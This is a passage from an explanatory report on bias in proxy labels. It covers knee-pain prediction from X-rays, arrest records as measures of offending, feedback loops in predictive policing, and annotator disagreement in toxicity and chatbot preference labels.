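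In 2021, two members of Obermeyer's team and three other researchers tested this possibility. They trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray images to predict how much pain the patient had reported in a particular knee. A model trained on radiologists' grades could at best have reproduced their judgement, including anything they overlooked. A patient's report is much closer to the true outcome because the patient feels the pain.

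The researchers then tested the network on 1,295 other patients. On a 100-point scale, Black patients reported pain 10.6 points worse than the rest, nearly all of whom were white. Among knees that radiologists graded the same, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among knees with the same predicted pain, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43%. The network also accounted for more of the differences in pain by income and education than the grade did.

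The mix of patients in the training data mattered as well. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but more diverse sets of patients accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade, on average.

The choice of measure could affect who is considered for a knee replacement. Under a rule requiring both severe pain and severe damage, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify if the radiologist's grade measured the damage, and 22% if the network did. The researchers did not test whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

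The network also predicts any one person's pain poorly, explaining only 16% of the variation between patients, compared with 10% for the radiologist's grade. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) got a similar result (14%) from the same archive of X-rays, after cropping the images to the joint to remove marks that might reveal where each was taken. They did not examine racial differences, so their work supports the claim that X-rays contain some information about pain but does not confirm the 43% figure.

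Other work on that archive gives a reason for caution. Dartmouth Health describes models that could "predict" from a knee X-ray whether someone avoided beer or refried beans. A knee doesn't show what someone eats or drinks, so the models must have picked up unrelated patterns in the images. A network trained to predict pain could do the same. The 2021 team found no sign that theirs relied on such patterns or on where the X-ray was taken, and it predicted pain better than the radiologist's grade did, even within racial groups. But the team could not identify which features of the knee the network used, so a surgeon cannot yet check on an X-ray whether it has found real damage.

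## What does an arrest record say about offending?

Courts use rearrest as a label for reoffending, much as health systems use cost as a label for need. The records already exist, and people who commit more crimes are generally arrested more often. But an arrest also depends on whether anyone noticed or complained and on how the police responded.

### From offence to charge

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, describe criminal justice as a funnel, with cases dropping out at every stage. Police learn of an offence when somebody reports it or when officers discover it themselves, as they often do with drug possession and drunk driving. An officer who finds a suspect may make an arrest, issue a fine, or give an informal warning that usually leaves no record. The authorities then decide whether to charge the suspect,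 and a court decides whether to convict. The share of cases that drop out at each stage can differ by group or place.

Most crime reports come from the public. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures showing that about 80% come from victims and witnesses and 6% from police at the scene. Victims may not report a crime because they fear retaliation, know the offender or think the police will consider it trivial. According to research reviewed in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025), people's willingness to report depends more on whether they think the police are just than on whether they think the police are effective.

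Black Americans do not necessarily report crime less often than other Americans. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings.

The police may then decline to record a complaint. In Kensington, for example, they tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class ones. Akpinar and colleagues also mention documented cases in which police discouraged victims from complaining, to keep serious crime figures low.

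The table below gives a rough idea of how many offenses never lead to an arrest. The reporting rates come from a 2018 national survey of victims that Akpinar and colleagues cite. The arrest rates come from *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021), which used police files from 16 states. The last column multiplies the two rates, although they cover different years and places.

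| Offence | Victims who report it | Known offences that lead to an arrest | All offences that lead to an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | 61% | 50% | 31% |
| Simple assault | 38% | 50% | 19% |
| Robbery | 63% | 24% | 15% |
| Rape | 25% | 24% | 6% |

A label such as "rearrested within two years" captures a larger share of offenders than of offences, because repeat offenders risk arrest each time. If every robbery carries an independent 15% chance of arrest, someone who commits ten has an 80% chance of being arrested at least once. The real figure for frequent offenders is probably lower, since Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that such offenders are harder to catch for any single crime.

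### Drug offences

A robbery victim has a reason to call the police, but the buyer and seller of a drug both want to avoid them. Drug arrest records therefore depend heavily on where officers look.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived. They made the estimate by applying drug-use rates from a national health survey to a simulated population that matched the city's residents. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and about equally common in each racial group. But two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

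The map of estimated use relies on national rates, so it would miss anything unusual about drug use in a particular part of Oakland. It also places users at home, although they may buy or use drugs elsewhere. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than selling, and that most drug use happens indoors. Street dealing could still explain some of the concentration, though probably not a 200-fold difference.

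Zilka and colleagues make a more direct comparison that does not depend on where people use drugs. They calculated the arrest rate among people who told the same national survey that they had used or sold drugs in the past year. Black and Hispanic men had higher arrest rates than White men for drug offences and for drunk driving. This comparison would hold even if the groups sold drugs at different rates, because it includes only people who admitted the offence. Some respondents may have lied, and the survey leaves out prisoners. But the evidence suggests that arrests capture a larger share of Black men's drug offending than of White men's. A model trained on drug arrests would therefore overestimate Black men's drug offending relative to White men's.

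### Violent offences

Victims of violence can often describe the offender, so researchers can compare the offences known to police with the arrests that followed. Fogliato and colleagues did this using files that police sent to the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White. The files mostly list Hispanic people as White.

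| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Arrest rate, White offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 67% | 73% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 25% | 27% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 19% | 36% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 44% | 62% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 43% | 57% |

Arrest rates were similar for murder and rape, especially within states. For robbery and assault, police arrested a considerably larger share of White offenders, the opposite of the pattern for drugs.

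Much of this gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

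The gap for simple assault within a state averaged 6 percentage points across the 16 states, less than half the overall gap. Differences between states explained less of the gap for robbery, which still averaged 11 points within states.

The victim's race also mattered. Police made an arrest in 62% of aggravated assaults when both people were White, 43% when both were Black, and 51% when their races differed, whether the offender was White or Black. Fogliato and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the offender's race by adjusting statistically for factors such as injuries, weapons and whether the two people knew each other. Their estimate changed depending on which cases they included. White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested when the victim was White, but this pattern weakened or reversed when the victim was Black.

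### Neglect or distrust?

Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for why police would make fewer arrests in places where more offenders are Black, and both may be partly right.

One possible explanation is that police put less effort into assaults and robberies when the victims are Black, and save their limited resources for murder and rape. The lower arrest rates for assaults on Black victims by Black offenders are consistent with this. The number of officers per incident was unrelated to the share of offenders who were Black, so staffing does not obviously explain the pattern, and any neglect would have to be in how officers spend their time.

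The other explanation is distrust. Police often need victims and witnesses to identify a suspect, and people who have experienced over-policing and discrimination may not want to help. They may also fear retaliation. The files contain little evidence on this. Police closed about the same share of Black and White cases because the victim refused to cooperate. But they can use that category only after identifying and locating the offender and gathering enough evidence for an arrest, so it leaves out every case that failed earlier because nobody would talk.

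Differences in law and record-keeping may also contribute. Some places require officers to make an arrest when they respond to domestic violence, which would raise the arrest rate for simple assault.

Fogliato and colleagues give two reasons why a developer would need more than this dataset to correct a label by dividing each group's recorded reoffending by its arrest rate. The dataset contains only offences known to the police, and seldom shows why a case ended without an arrest. It also has no identifiers for offenders, so nobody can tell whether one person or ten people committed ten assaults. A developer would need to know this to convert the chance of arrest for each offence into a chance for each person over two years.

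The developer cannot assume which way the label is biased. Suppose that in both Memphis and Nashville, 30% of the people released from jail commit one simple assault that the police learn about. At each city's arrest rate, the records would show about 8% reoffending in Memphis and 16% in Nashville. A risk tool trained on both cities would tend to underestimate the risk of people who resemble Memphis's offenders, most of whom are Black. For drug offences, it would tend to overestimate the risk of Black defendants. A developer who lowered every Black defendant's score to offset biased policing might correct the error for drugs and worsen it for assault. Researchers have therefore calculated bounds on the error rates of COMPAS under different assumptions about how much offending the records miss.

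### The case for violent arrests

Many researchers accept that arrests for minor crimes are biased and test their tools on violent arrests instead. A 2016 study of racial bias in risk assessment called violent arrests "the most unbiased criterion" available. Fogliato and colleagues summarise the evidence for this view. The racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches the mix that victims describe in national surveys, which include crimes nobody reported to the police. Earlier studies of police files found that Black offenders were, if anything, less likely to be arrested. Officers also have less discretion over a serious assault than over marijuana possession.

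This is good evidence against the idea that biased arrests explain most of the racial difference in violent arrests nationally. But a risk tool scores individuals, and a national average can hide large errors that cancel out. If police arrest 26% of offenders in one city and 54% in another, the label is unreliable for comparing people across the two cities, even if the national racial mix is right. Arrest rates also vary by offence. Police make arrests in relatively few rapes, so a tool trained on all violent arrests could rate a likely rapist as safer than someone equally likely to commit an aggravated assault.

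The same errors also affect the features a tool uses, since a person's criminal history is itself a list of past arrests or convictions.

Fogliato and colleagues do not identify a better measure that covers the whole country. Surveys that ask people about their own offending do not depend on police records, but most cover young people in a few places. Violent arrests may well be the least biased label available to a court. Their study shows why a court should still check local arrest rates before relying on this label.

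### Estimating the offences nobody recorded

Zilka and colleagues tried to measure how much unequal arrest rates affect existing risk tools. They used court records from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, because these identify individuals and so show each person's history. They sampled 10,000 people from the records for 1992 to 2012 and calculated their scores on four published tools. They compared Black and White people of the same sex and age group who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The average differences in scores were small, at most 2.8% of a tool's range.

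People with the same number of arrests may have committed different numbers of offences. Suppose police make an arrest for 10% of Black users' drug offences and 5% of White users'. Two arrests would then correspond to about 20 offences by a Black user and about 40 by a White user. A Black user who had also committed 40 offences would have about four arrests, so a tool that counts arrests would give him a higher score than the White user.

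To compare people with similar offending, Zilka and colleagues estimated the missing offences in each group as

missing offences = λ × (arrests / arrest rate) − arrests

They calculated arrest rates by age, sex and race from national surveys, using people's own accounts for drugs and drunk driving and victims' accounts for property and violent crime. They assigned a fraction λ of all estimated offences to people who already had an arrest record. They distributed the missing offences at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests for that crime, and then matched people again on the new totals.

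| Tool | Black–White gap, matched on arrests | Black–White gap, matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The figures are percentages of each tool's range, and Black people had the higher scores. The first tool runs from 1 to 6, so a gap of 7.1% is about a third of a point. A gap of that size would leave many people's scores unchanged but could move some over a cut-off.

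The estimates depend on several assumptions. The main results set λ to 1, which assumes that people with an arrest record committed every estimated offence. Zilka and colleagues also tried values down to 0.3 and varied how strongly past arrests determined who was assigned the missing offences. The gaps between Black and White people remained fairly stable, but the results for Hispanic people did not, partly because the victim survey had too few cases to estimate their arrest rates.

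A more serious limitation is that national arrest rates may be wrong for Harris County, as the contrast between Memphis and Nashville suggests. When Zilka and colleagues doubled the arrest rates for Black people to test the effect of a larger racial difference, the gap on the first tool rose only from 7.1% to 8.5%. They did not test equal arrest rates, so it is unclear how much of the gap the random allocation of offences would have produced on its own. The study makes a good case that a comparison based on arrests can hide bias, but the size of that bias is much less certain.

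The results are compatible with the lower arrest rates that Fogliato and colleagues found for Black offenders in robbery and assault. Zilka and colleagues think drug and drunk-driving arrests probably explain much of the bias in the first tool. That tool is supposed to assess people for crime in general and counts convictions of every kind, so unequal drug enforcement raises people's scores.

### How patrols can confirm a false forecast

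Police departments also use past records to forecast crime and decide where to patrol. If officers then find more crime in those places because more of them are looking, the new records can seem to confirm the forecasts.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug crime, but police have patrolled District A more, so the records show 60 offences there and 40 in District B. The department has 100 officers, each of whom finds one offence a month in either district. Software recommends dividing the officers in proportion to the records, so the department sends 60 to A and 40 to B. After a month, they have found another 60 offences in A and 40 in B, which brings the totals to 120 and 80, and the software recommends the same split again. The department now has twice as much data suggesting that A has more drug crime, although the two districts have the same amount.

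Lum and Isaac simulated a stronger version of this loop with a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime-forecasting software. Using Oakland's drug records, the algorithm would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate for White residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added that crime to the algorithm's data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other areas grew over the year.

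Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that a small real difference can have the same effect. In their model, one officer chooses between two districts each day, with probabilities proportional to the crimes recorded in each so far. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the officer will eventually spend nearly all of the time in the second. This shift can be very slow. If both districts start with 100 records, the second will have only about 56% of the total by the time the first reaches 1,000. Software that discards old records shifts faster, because new discoveries make up more of its data.

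Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they come in whether or not an officer is present. Ensign and colleagues found that the loop persisted when the model also used officers' discoveries. They proposed discarding discoveries in proportion to how often police visit. If officers spend 90% of their time in one of two equally criminal districts, they will make 90 discoveries there for every 10 in the other. Dropping 90% of the first group and 10% of the second leaves nine in each. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the true crime rates, but the method depends on residents reporting crime at the same rate everywhere.

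PredPol objected that it did not use arrests or predict drug crime. Its defenders also argued that patrols deter crime, so extra officers need not lead to extra arrests. A trial in Pittsburgh supports this argument. According to Akpinar and colleagues, police made four arrests during 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots, while serious violence fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. But a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant fall in crime, and R Street's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that several researchers behind a favourable trial in Los Angeles and Kent had a financial stake in PredPol.

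Removing arrests from the data would still leave it biased. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, using a survey of how often residents of each district were victims and how often they reported it. They trained their models only on victims' reports, with no feedback from patrols. The predicted hot spots still moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting towards districts where people reported more. Following the predictions would have put too many police in some areas and too few in others.

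In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) tested whether PredPol's algorithm is worse than the simpler maps of recent crime that police already use. They simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions. The simpler maps produced feedback loops too. PredPol detected the most crime in seven of the eight cases and gave the most equal average police presence to Black and White neighbourhoods in five. But with PredPol, police became more concentrated in particular neighbourhoods over time in all eight cases, compared with six for a map based on the past month and three for one based on a longer period.

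The direction of racial bias depended on which crimes were in the data. In a simulation using Baltimore's crime records, PredPol's algorithm shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but in most cases towards White neighbourhoods when it used all recorded crimes. The simulation assumed that patrols do not deter crime. It also treated the records as a complete list of crimes and assumed the same reporting rate everywhere, so it could not measure the bias already in them.

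## What biases enter when human judgements serve as labels?

A label that records someone's opinion, such as a moderator's verdict on a comment or a manager's score for an employee, can be biased even when every case is recorded, because the person judging may be harsher on one group's words or work. Police records, by contrast, misstate offending largely because many offences never reach them.

Researchers know most about bias in human labels from online comments, because they can show the same comment to many people and compare the answers. A platform pays annotators to label comments as toxic, a loose term for hateful, abusive or offensive. It then trains a model on those labels to flag or hide new comments.

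### The dialect penalty

Early evidence came from studying African American English, a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. A program estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in the dialect. The higher this estimate, the more often crowdworkers had called the tweet "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35). Models trained on these labels learned the pattern. Among tweets that crowdworkers considered inoffensive, the model trained on the first collection flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in the English typical of white users.

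People who use the dialect might also tweet about different things, so the researchers ran an experiment on 1,351 of the tweets. One group of annotators saw only each tweet's text, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider its author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

| What annotators were told | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
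|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| The likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| The author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

The text was the same each time, so annotators' assumptions about it accounted for much of the original rating. (The fall from 26.9% to 23.2% could be due to chance.) The experiment doesn't prove that the lower ratings are correct. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

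Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in five datasets, one of which Davidson and Weber had helped to create. They trained a simple model on each dataset and ran it on tweets by people whose vocabulary was typical of Black or of white neighbourhoods. The model trained on Davidson and Weber's data classified 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. In nine of eleven such comparisons, Black-aligned tweets were flagged more often, and in one there was no difference. White-aligned tweets were flagged more often only for a "racism" label that the model hardly ever used.

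Nobody had labelled these test tweets, so part of the gap could reflect real differences between the two groups of tweets. One reclaimed slur was 15 times as common in the Black-aligned tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same word, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

### Beliefs matter more than race

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that hiring more Black annotators would be enough. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and then answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard scale of racist attitudes.

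For posts that were hostile to Black people, scores on that scale had a correlation of −0.57 with ratings of how racist the posts were, so differences in belief account for about a third of the variation between annotators. For harmless posts in African American English, the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white annotators did not differ measurably in how offensive they found the harmless posts, but the study used only five such posts and had about 80 Black participants, so it could have missed a small difference. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

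Sap and colleagues also checked whose views were reflected in Perspective API, a widely used commercial service that scores text for toxicity. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of the other annotators (0.17). The difference was of borderline statistical significance, and they describe this part of the work as a pilot.

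### Insiders and outsiders

More recent work includes ratings from the people a post is about. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 annotators rated 6,822 posts about eight groups. Half of each post's ratings came from members of the group it was about and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

Outsiders were more lenient than insiders about some groups and stricter about others. The cases where only outsiders saw harm were mainly in posts about women, Jewish people, Black people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw, and for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people the two kinds of disagreement were more balanced. A developer therefore cannot correct outsiders' labels by raising or lowering them all by the same amount. A language model had written the posts for an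 earlier dataset, so the percentages may differ for posts written by people.

Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating insiders' labels as the gold standard. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with ModelCitizens, shows how little insiders can agree. The study covers reclaimed slurs, words that were once used only to insult a group but that some of its members now use with pride or affection. Members of the targeted groups judged 100 posts for each of three slurs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement averaged 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people.

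Only 21 people took part, recruited through professional networks in AI, so the exact figures mean little. The reasons for disagreement are more informative. The posts often lacked information that annotators needed, above all who had written them. Annotators answered twice whether a moderation system should report each post, once imagining an author from the group and once an outsider. For the slur against Black people, Perspective's scores were closer to the judgements for outsiders. They differed from the share of annotators who wanted the post reported by an average of 14 percentage points when annotators imagined an outsider, and 42 points when they imagined a Black author.

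Training data probably explains part of this, because it contains plenty of friendly swearing but very few friendly slurs. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite a 2021 test of four models, two of them commercial. The models correctly passed only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs, yet handled harmless swearing almost perfectly.

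### Reviews, hiring and admissions

Bias is much harder to isolate in appraisals than in comment labels, because a platform can show one comment to fifty people but a company cannot have fifty managers supervise the same employee for a year. One way to look for bias in an appraisal is to compare the rating with what happened afterwards.

*"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) examines records of about 30,000 management-track employees at a large retail chain. Women received higher performance ratings than men, but about 8% lower ratings for "potential", a manager's forecast of how far someone can rise. The forecasts for women were too low, because women went on to outperform men with the same potential rating. Differences in potential ratings accounted for up to half of the gender gap in promotions. A model trained with this company's performance scores as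 labels would be fairly favourable to women, while one trained with its potential scores would be unfavourable to them, although the same managers supplied both.

Past admissions decisions can carry bias in the same way. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A Blot on the Profession*, describe a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants, designed to imitate its human selectors. It imitated them well, which made it a success by the usual test of agreement with the label, but also meant that it marked down women and people with non-European names. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality concluded that as many as 60 applicants a year might have missed an interview as a result.

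The most famous case is much less well documented. In October 2018, Reuters reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that Amazon had spent several years building software to score job applicants from one to five stars. According to Reuters' unnamed sources, the software learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men. It gave lower scores to CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the software neutral to those terms but could not be sure that no others were lowering women's scores, and it had disbanded the team by early 2017.

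The Reuters report does not establish that the model learned from sexist hiring decisions, though writers often cite the case as proof. It does not identify the label the software was trained to predict. If the software scored applicants by their resemblance to past applicants, the shortage of women among those past applicants could have produced the result even if recruiters had judged every woman fairly. No one published the size of the penalty. Reuters' sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but did not rely on them alone, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. It is unknown whether any woman lost a job because of the tool.

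### Ratings that train chatbots

Developers of chatbots also depend on human judgement. In the usual procedure, annotators see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A and 30% prefer B. The reward model fits these preferences by scoring A higher than B by 0.85, the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3. Training then pushes the chatbot towards A for every user. The scores would be the same even if the 30% all belonged to one group.

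Labels depend on who the annotators are. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety, Inclusivity, and Model Behavior*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. Liu and Roth's survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) cites research showing that the choice of annotators and the phrasing of the question both affect how much annotators disagree about chatbot answers.

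### How a majority vote removes a minority's view

Most datasets keep one label per item, usually the one that most annotators chose. Suppose seven annotators from Group 1 and three from Group 2 judge a set of comments. Whenever the members of each group agree with one another but the two groups disagree, Group 1's judgement becomes the label, and the finished dataset doesn't show that Group 2 took part.

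The result is similar when the larger group is divided. Suppose everyone in Group 2 finds a comment offensive, each member of Group 1 has a 20% chance of finding it offensive, and the label "offensive" requires more than half of the votes.

| Annotators from Group 1 | Annotators from Group 2 | Chance that the label is "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% |
| 3 | 7 | 100% |
| 700 | 300 | practically 0% |

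Opinions are the same in every row. Hiring more annotators in the same proportions makes matters worse for Group 2, because the smaller group's view sometimes wins by chance when there are few annotators. With 1,000 annotators, about 440 will vote "offensive" and about 560 will reliably outvote them.

Real panels of annotators are often small. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers of the relevant dialect check each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic for sexism. The annotators split two to one on 43% of the comments that ended up labelled "sexist" and 28% of those labelled "not sexist". Each panel had two men and one woman, so the men could outvote her on whether a comment demeaned women.

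Scoring models against the single label also hid the kinds of errors they made. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and a smaller model trained on the comments had similar overall scores (0.80 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect). But GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag harmless material about gender, such as religious advice on modest dress, while the smaller model missed sexism that was only implied. A platform that compared only the scores would not learn that using GPT-5.6 Terra would silence more people, while using the smaller model would protect fewer people from sexism.

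### Is disagreement a mistake?

The traditional view is that annotators disagree because some make errors, such as when they are tired or misread the instructions, and that a majority vote corrects these errors. The opposing view, perspectivism, holds that people can reasonably interpret the same comment differently, so a vote discards information.

Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators were careful. They correctly labelled at least 95% of hidden test comments with obvious answers, and when shown a comment again, they repeated their earlier answer 93% of the time. But they disagreed with each other on 34% of comments, and one Moroccan annotator labelled 55% of comments sexist while another labelled 33%. The annotators seem to have consistently applied different thresholds for sexism.

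*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement between annotators who label the safety of chatbot answers, which a majority vote does not distinguish. An annotator may have misunderstood the task, for example by judging the user's dangerous question instead of the chatbot's answer. The rules may be unclear, as when they ban offensive language without specifying whether a history lesson may quote it. Or people may hold different values. Better training addresses the first cause and clearer rules address the second, but the third requires a decision about whose values should count. Because people often explain their own decisions inaccurately, the researchers infer each annotator's working rules from their labels, using a list of 483 concepts such as "ammunition". In tests on language models acting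 as annotators, the inferred rules predicted over 80% of labels. The researchers admit that unclear rules and differing values are often hard to tell apart.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* offers a statistical way to tell error from real variation. It treats an annotator as a measuring instrument and relates the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t to five quantities:

- μ_j, the reading of the item that people share
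- δ_ij, how far this annotator's own considered reading departs from it
- β_j, how hard the item is for everyone
- ρ_i, the annotator's general habits, such as strictness or lack of expertise
- σ_ijt, passing influences such as tiredness

On the traditional view, δ is zero, so every departure from μ is a mistake. If δ is large, a departure may be what the annotator meant. If one annotator calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive, another calls it harmless, and both give the same answers a month later, they are using different standards. An annotator whose answer changes has probably made a slip or found the sentence ambiguous.

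A developer needs several annotators per item and some repeated judgements to estimate these quantities. The paper uses a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs, and explained their answers. Two months later they reviewed everyone's answers, including their own, without knowing whose they were. Errors measured against the consensus depended heavily on the item, with rates of very roughly 6% for clear items and 35% for ambiguous ones. When each person's own later verdict was the standard instead, errors varied a great deal between people but hardly depended on the item.

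The evidence is mixed for the paper's conclusion that individual readings describe this task better than one shared truth does. When the four annotators judged one another's answers, acceptance varied almost as much between items as between judges (standard deviations of 0.97 and 1.08), which suggests that some items were harder for everyone, as well as that judges had different standards. The paper treats the tendency of particular pairs to accept each other's answers as the main sign of differing interpretations, but this effect was weaker (0.48), and the paper acknowledges that such pairs may share a bad habit instead. Four people are also too few to show how annotators in general differ, so this first result is less persuasive than the method.

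Statistical methods cannot show which disagreements between annotators deserve respect, because that depends on the true outcome. If a platform wants to know how readers react to a comment, their differing reactions are part of the answer. But a prejudiced manager's low score is an error when the outcome is how well an employee works, even if the manager is sincere and consistent. Toxicity falls between these cases. Annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive, so a platform that keeps every perspective will also keep those ratings.

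### Which remedies have been tested

Telling annotators about dialect or race had the clearest measured effect. It reduced by roughly a quarter the share of answers saying that a tweet could offend someone. Other kinds of context have had less consistent effects. Suvarna and colleagues had a language model write a comment before and after each post, to mimic a conversation. Insiders and outsiders then agreed more often about posts concerning Black and Asian people, but less often about posts concerning the other six groups.

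Detailed guidelines can make annotators consistent on clear cases, but they seem to do less to reduce bias or settle borderline cases. The crowdworkers behind Davidson and Weber's dataset were told to judge the whole tweet in context, however offensive a single word might be, yet the model trained on their labels showed the widest racial gap of the five. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave their annotators eight illustrated types of sexism and pairs of similar comments, one sexist and one not, but the annotators still disagreed on a third of comments. Neither project tested labelling without guidelines, so the guidelines may have prevented worse bias or disagreement. Liu and Roth also cite work in which different demographic groups gave systematically different answers under the same guidelines.

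Choosing annotators carefully has helped less than its supporters hoped. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled one of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues tested, but the model trained on it still classified Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones, though both rates were low (2.3% against 1.2%). Suvarna and colleagues trained the same language model separately on three sets of labels and tested each version on 669 posts. The version trained on insiders' labels was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 74.9% for a majority vote of insiders and outsiders and 72.3% for outsiders' labels alone. The first two differ by only two posts, and the test used insiders' labels as the correct answers, which favoured the version trained on them.

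The last option is to keep every label. A developer can train the model on "soft" labels, which count a comment as two-thirds sexist if two of three annotators called it sexist, or train it to predict each annotator's answer separately. Soft labels preserve the amount of disagreement but not its source. In the example of the ten annotators, a label of 0.44 could mean that one group is unanimous or that everybody is undecided. Predicting each annotator's answer separately preserves the source of disagreement, provided the developer knows who the annotators are.

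On the Arabic comments, both methods matched the majority label about as well as ordinary training did. For one model, the average error in predicting the share of the panel that would call a comment sexist fell from 26 percentage points with ordinary labels to 24 with soft labels and 22 with separate predictions. Soft labels improved predictions for comments that divided the panel but worsened them for unanimous ones. Neither method reliably identified which comments would be divisive, so a platform could not use either to find the comments that most need a human moderator. The gain was larger for chatbots. Ali and colleagues found that training on the full range of ratings reduced toxic answers by about 53% more than training on the majority's ratings.

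A platform could instead leave the labels unchanged and raise its model's threshold for flagging content. This would reduce wrongful flags on African American English, but Sabadin and colleagues point out that it would also let through more abuse aimed at its speakers.

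## Can a biased proxy be detected without the true outcome?

A fairness test that compares a model's predictions with biased records will show few problems if the model has learned the same bias, as happened with the health risk score. A developer usually needs information beyond the label to detect the bias.

### Testing a model on biased labels

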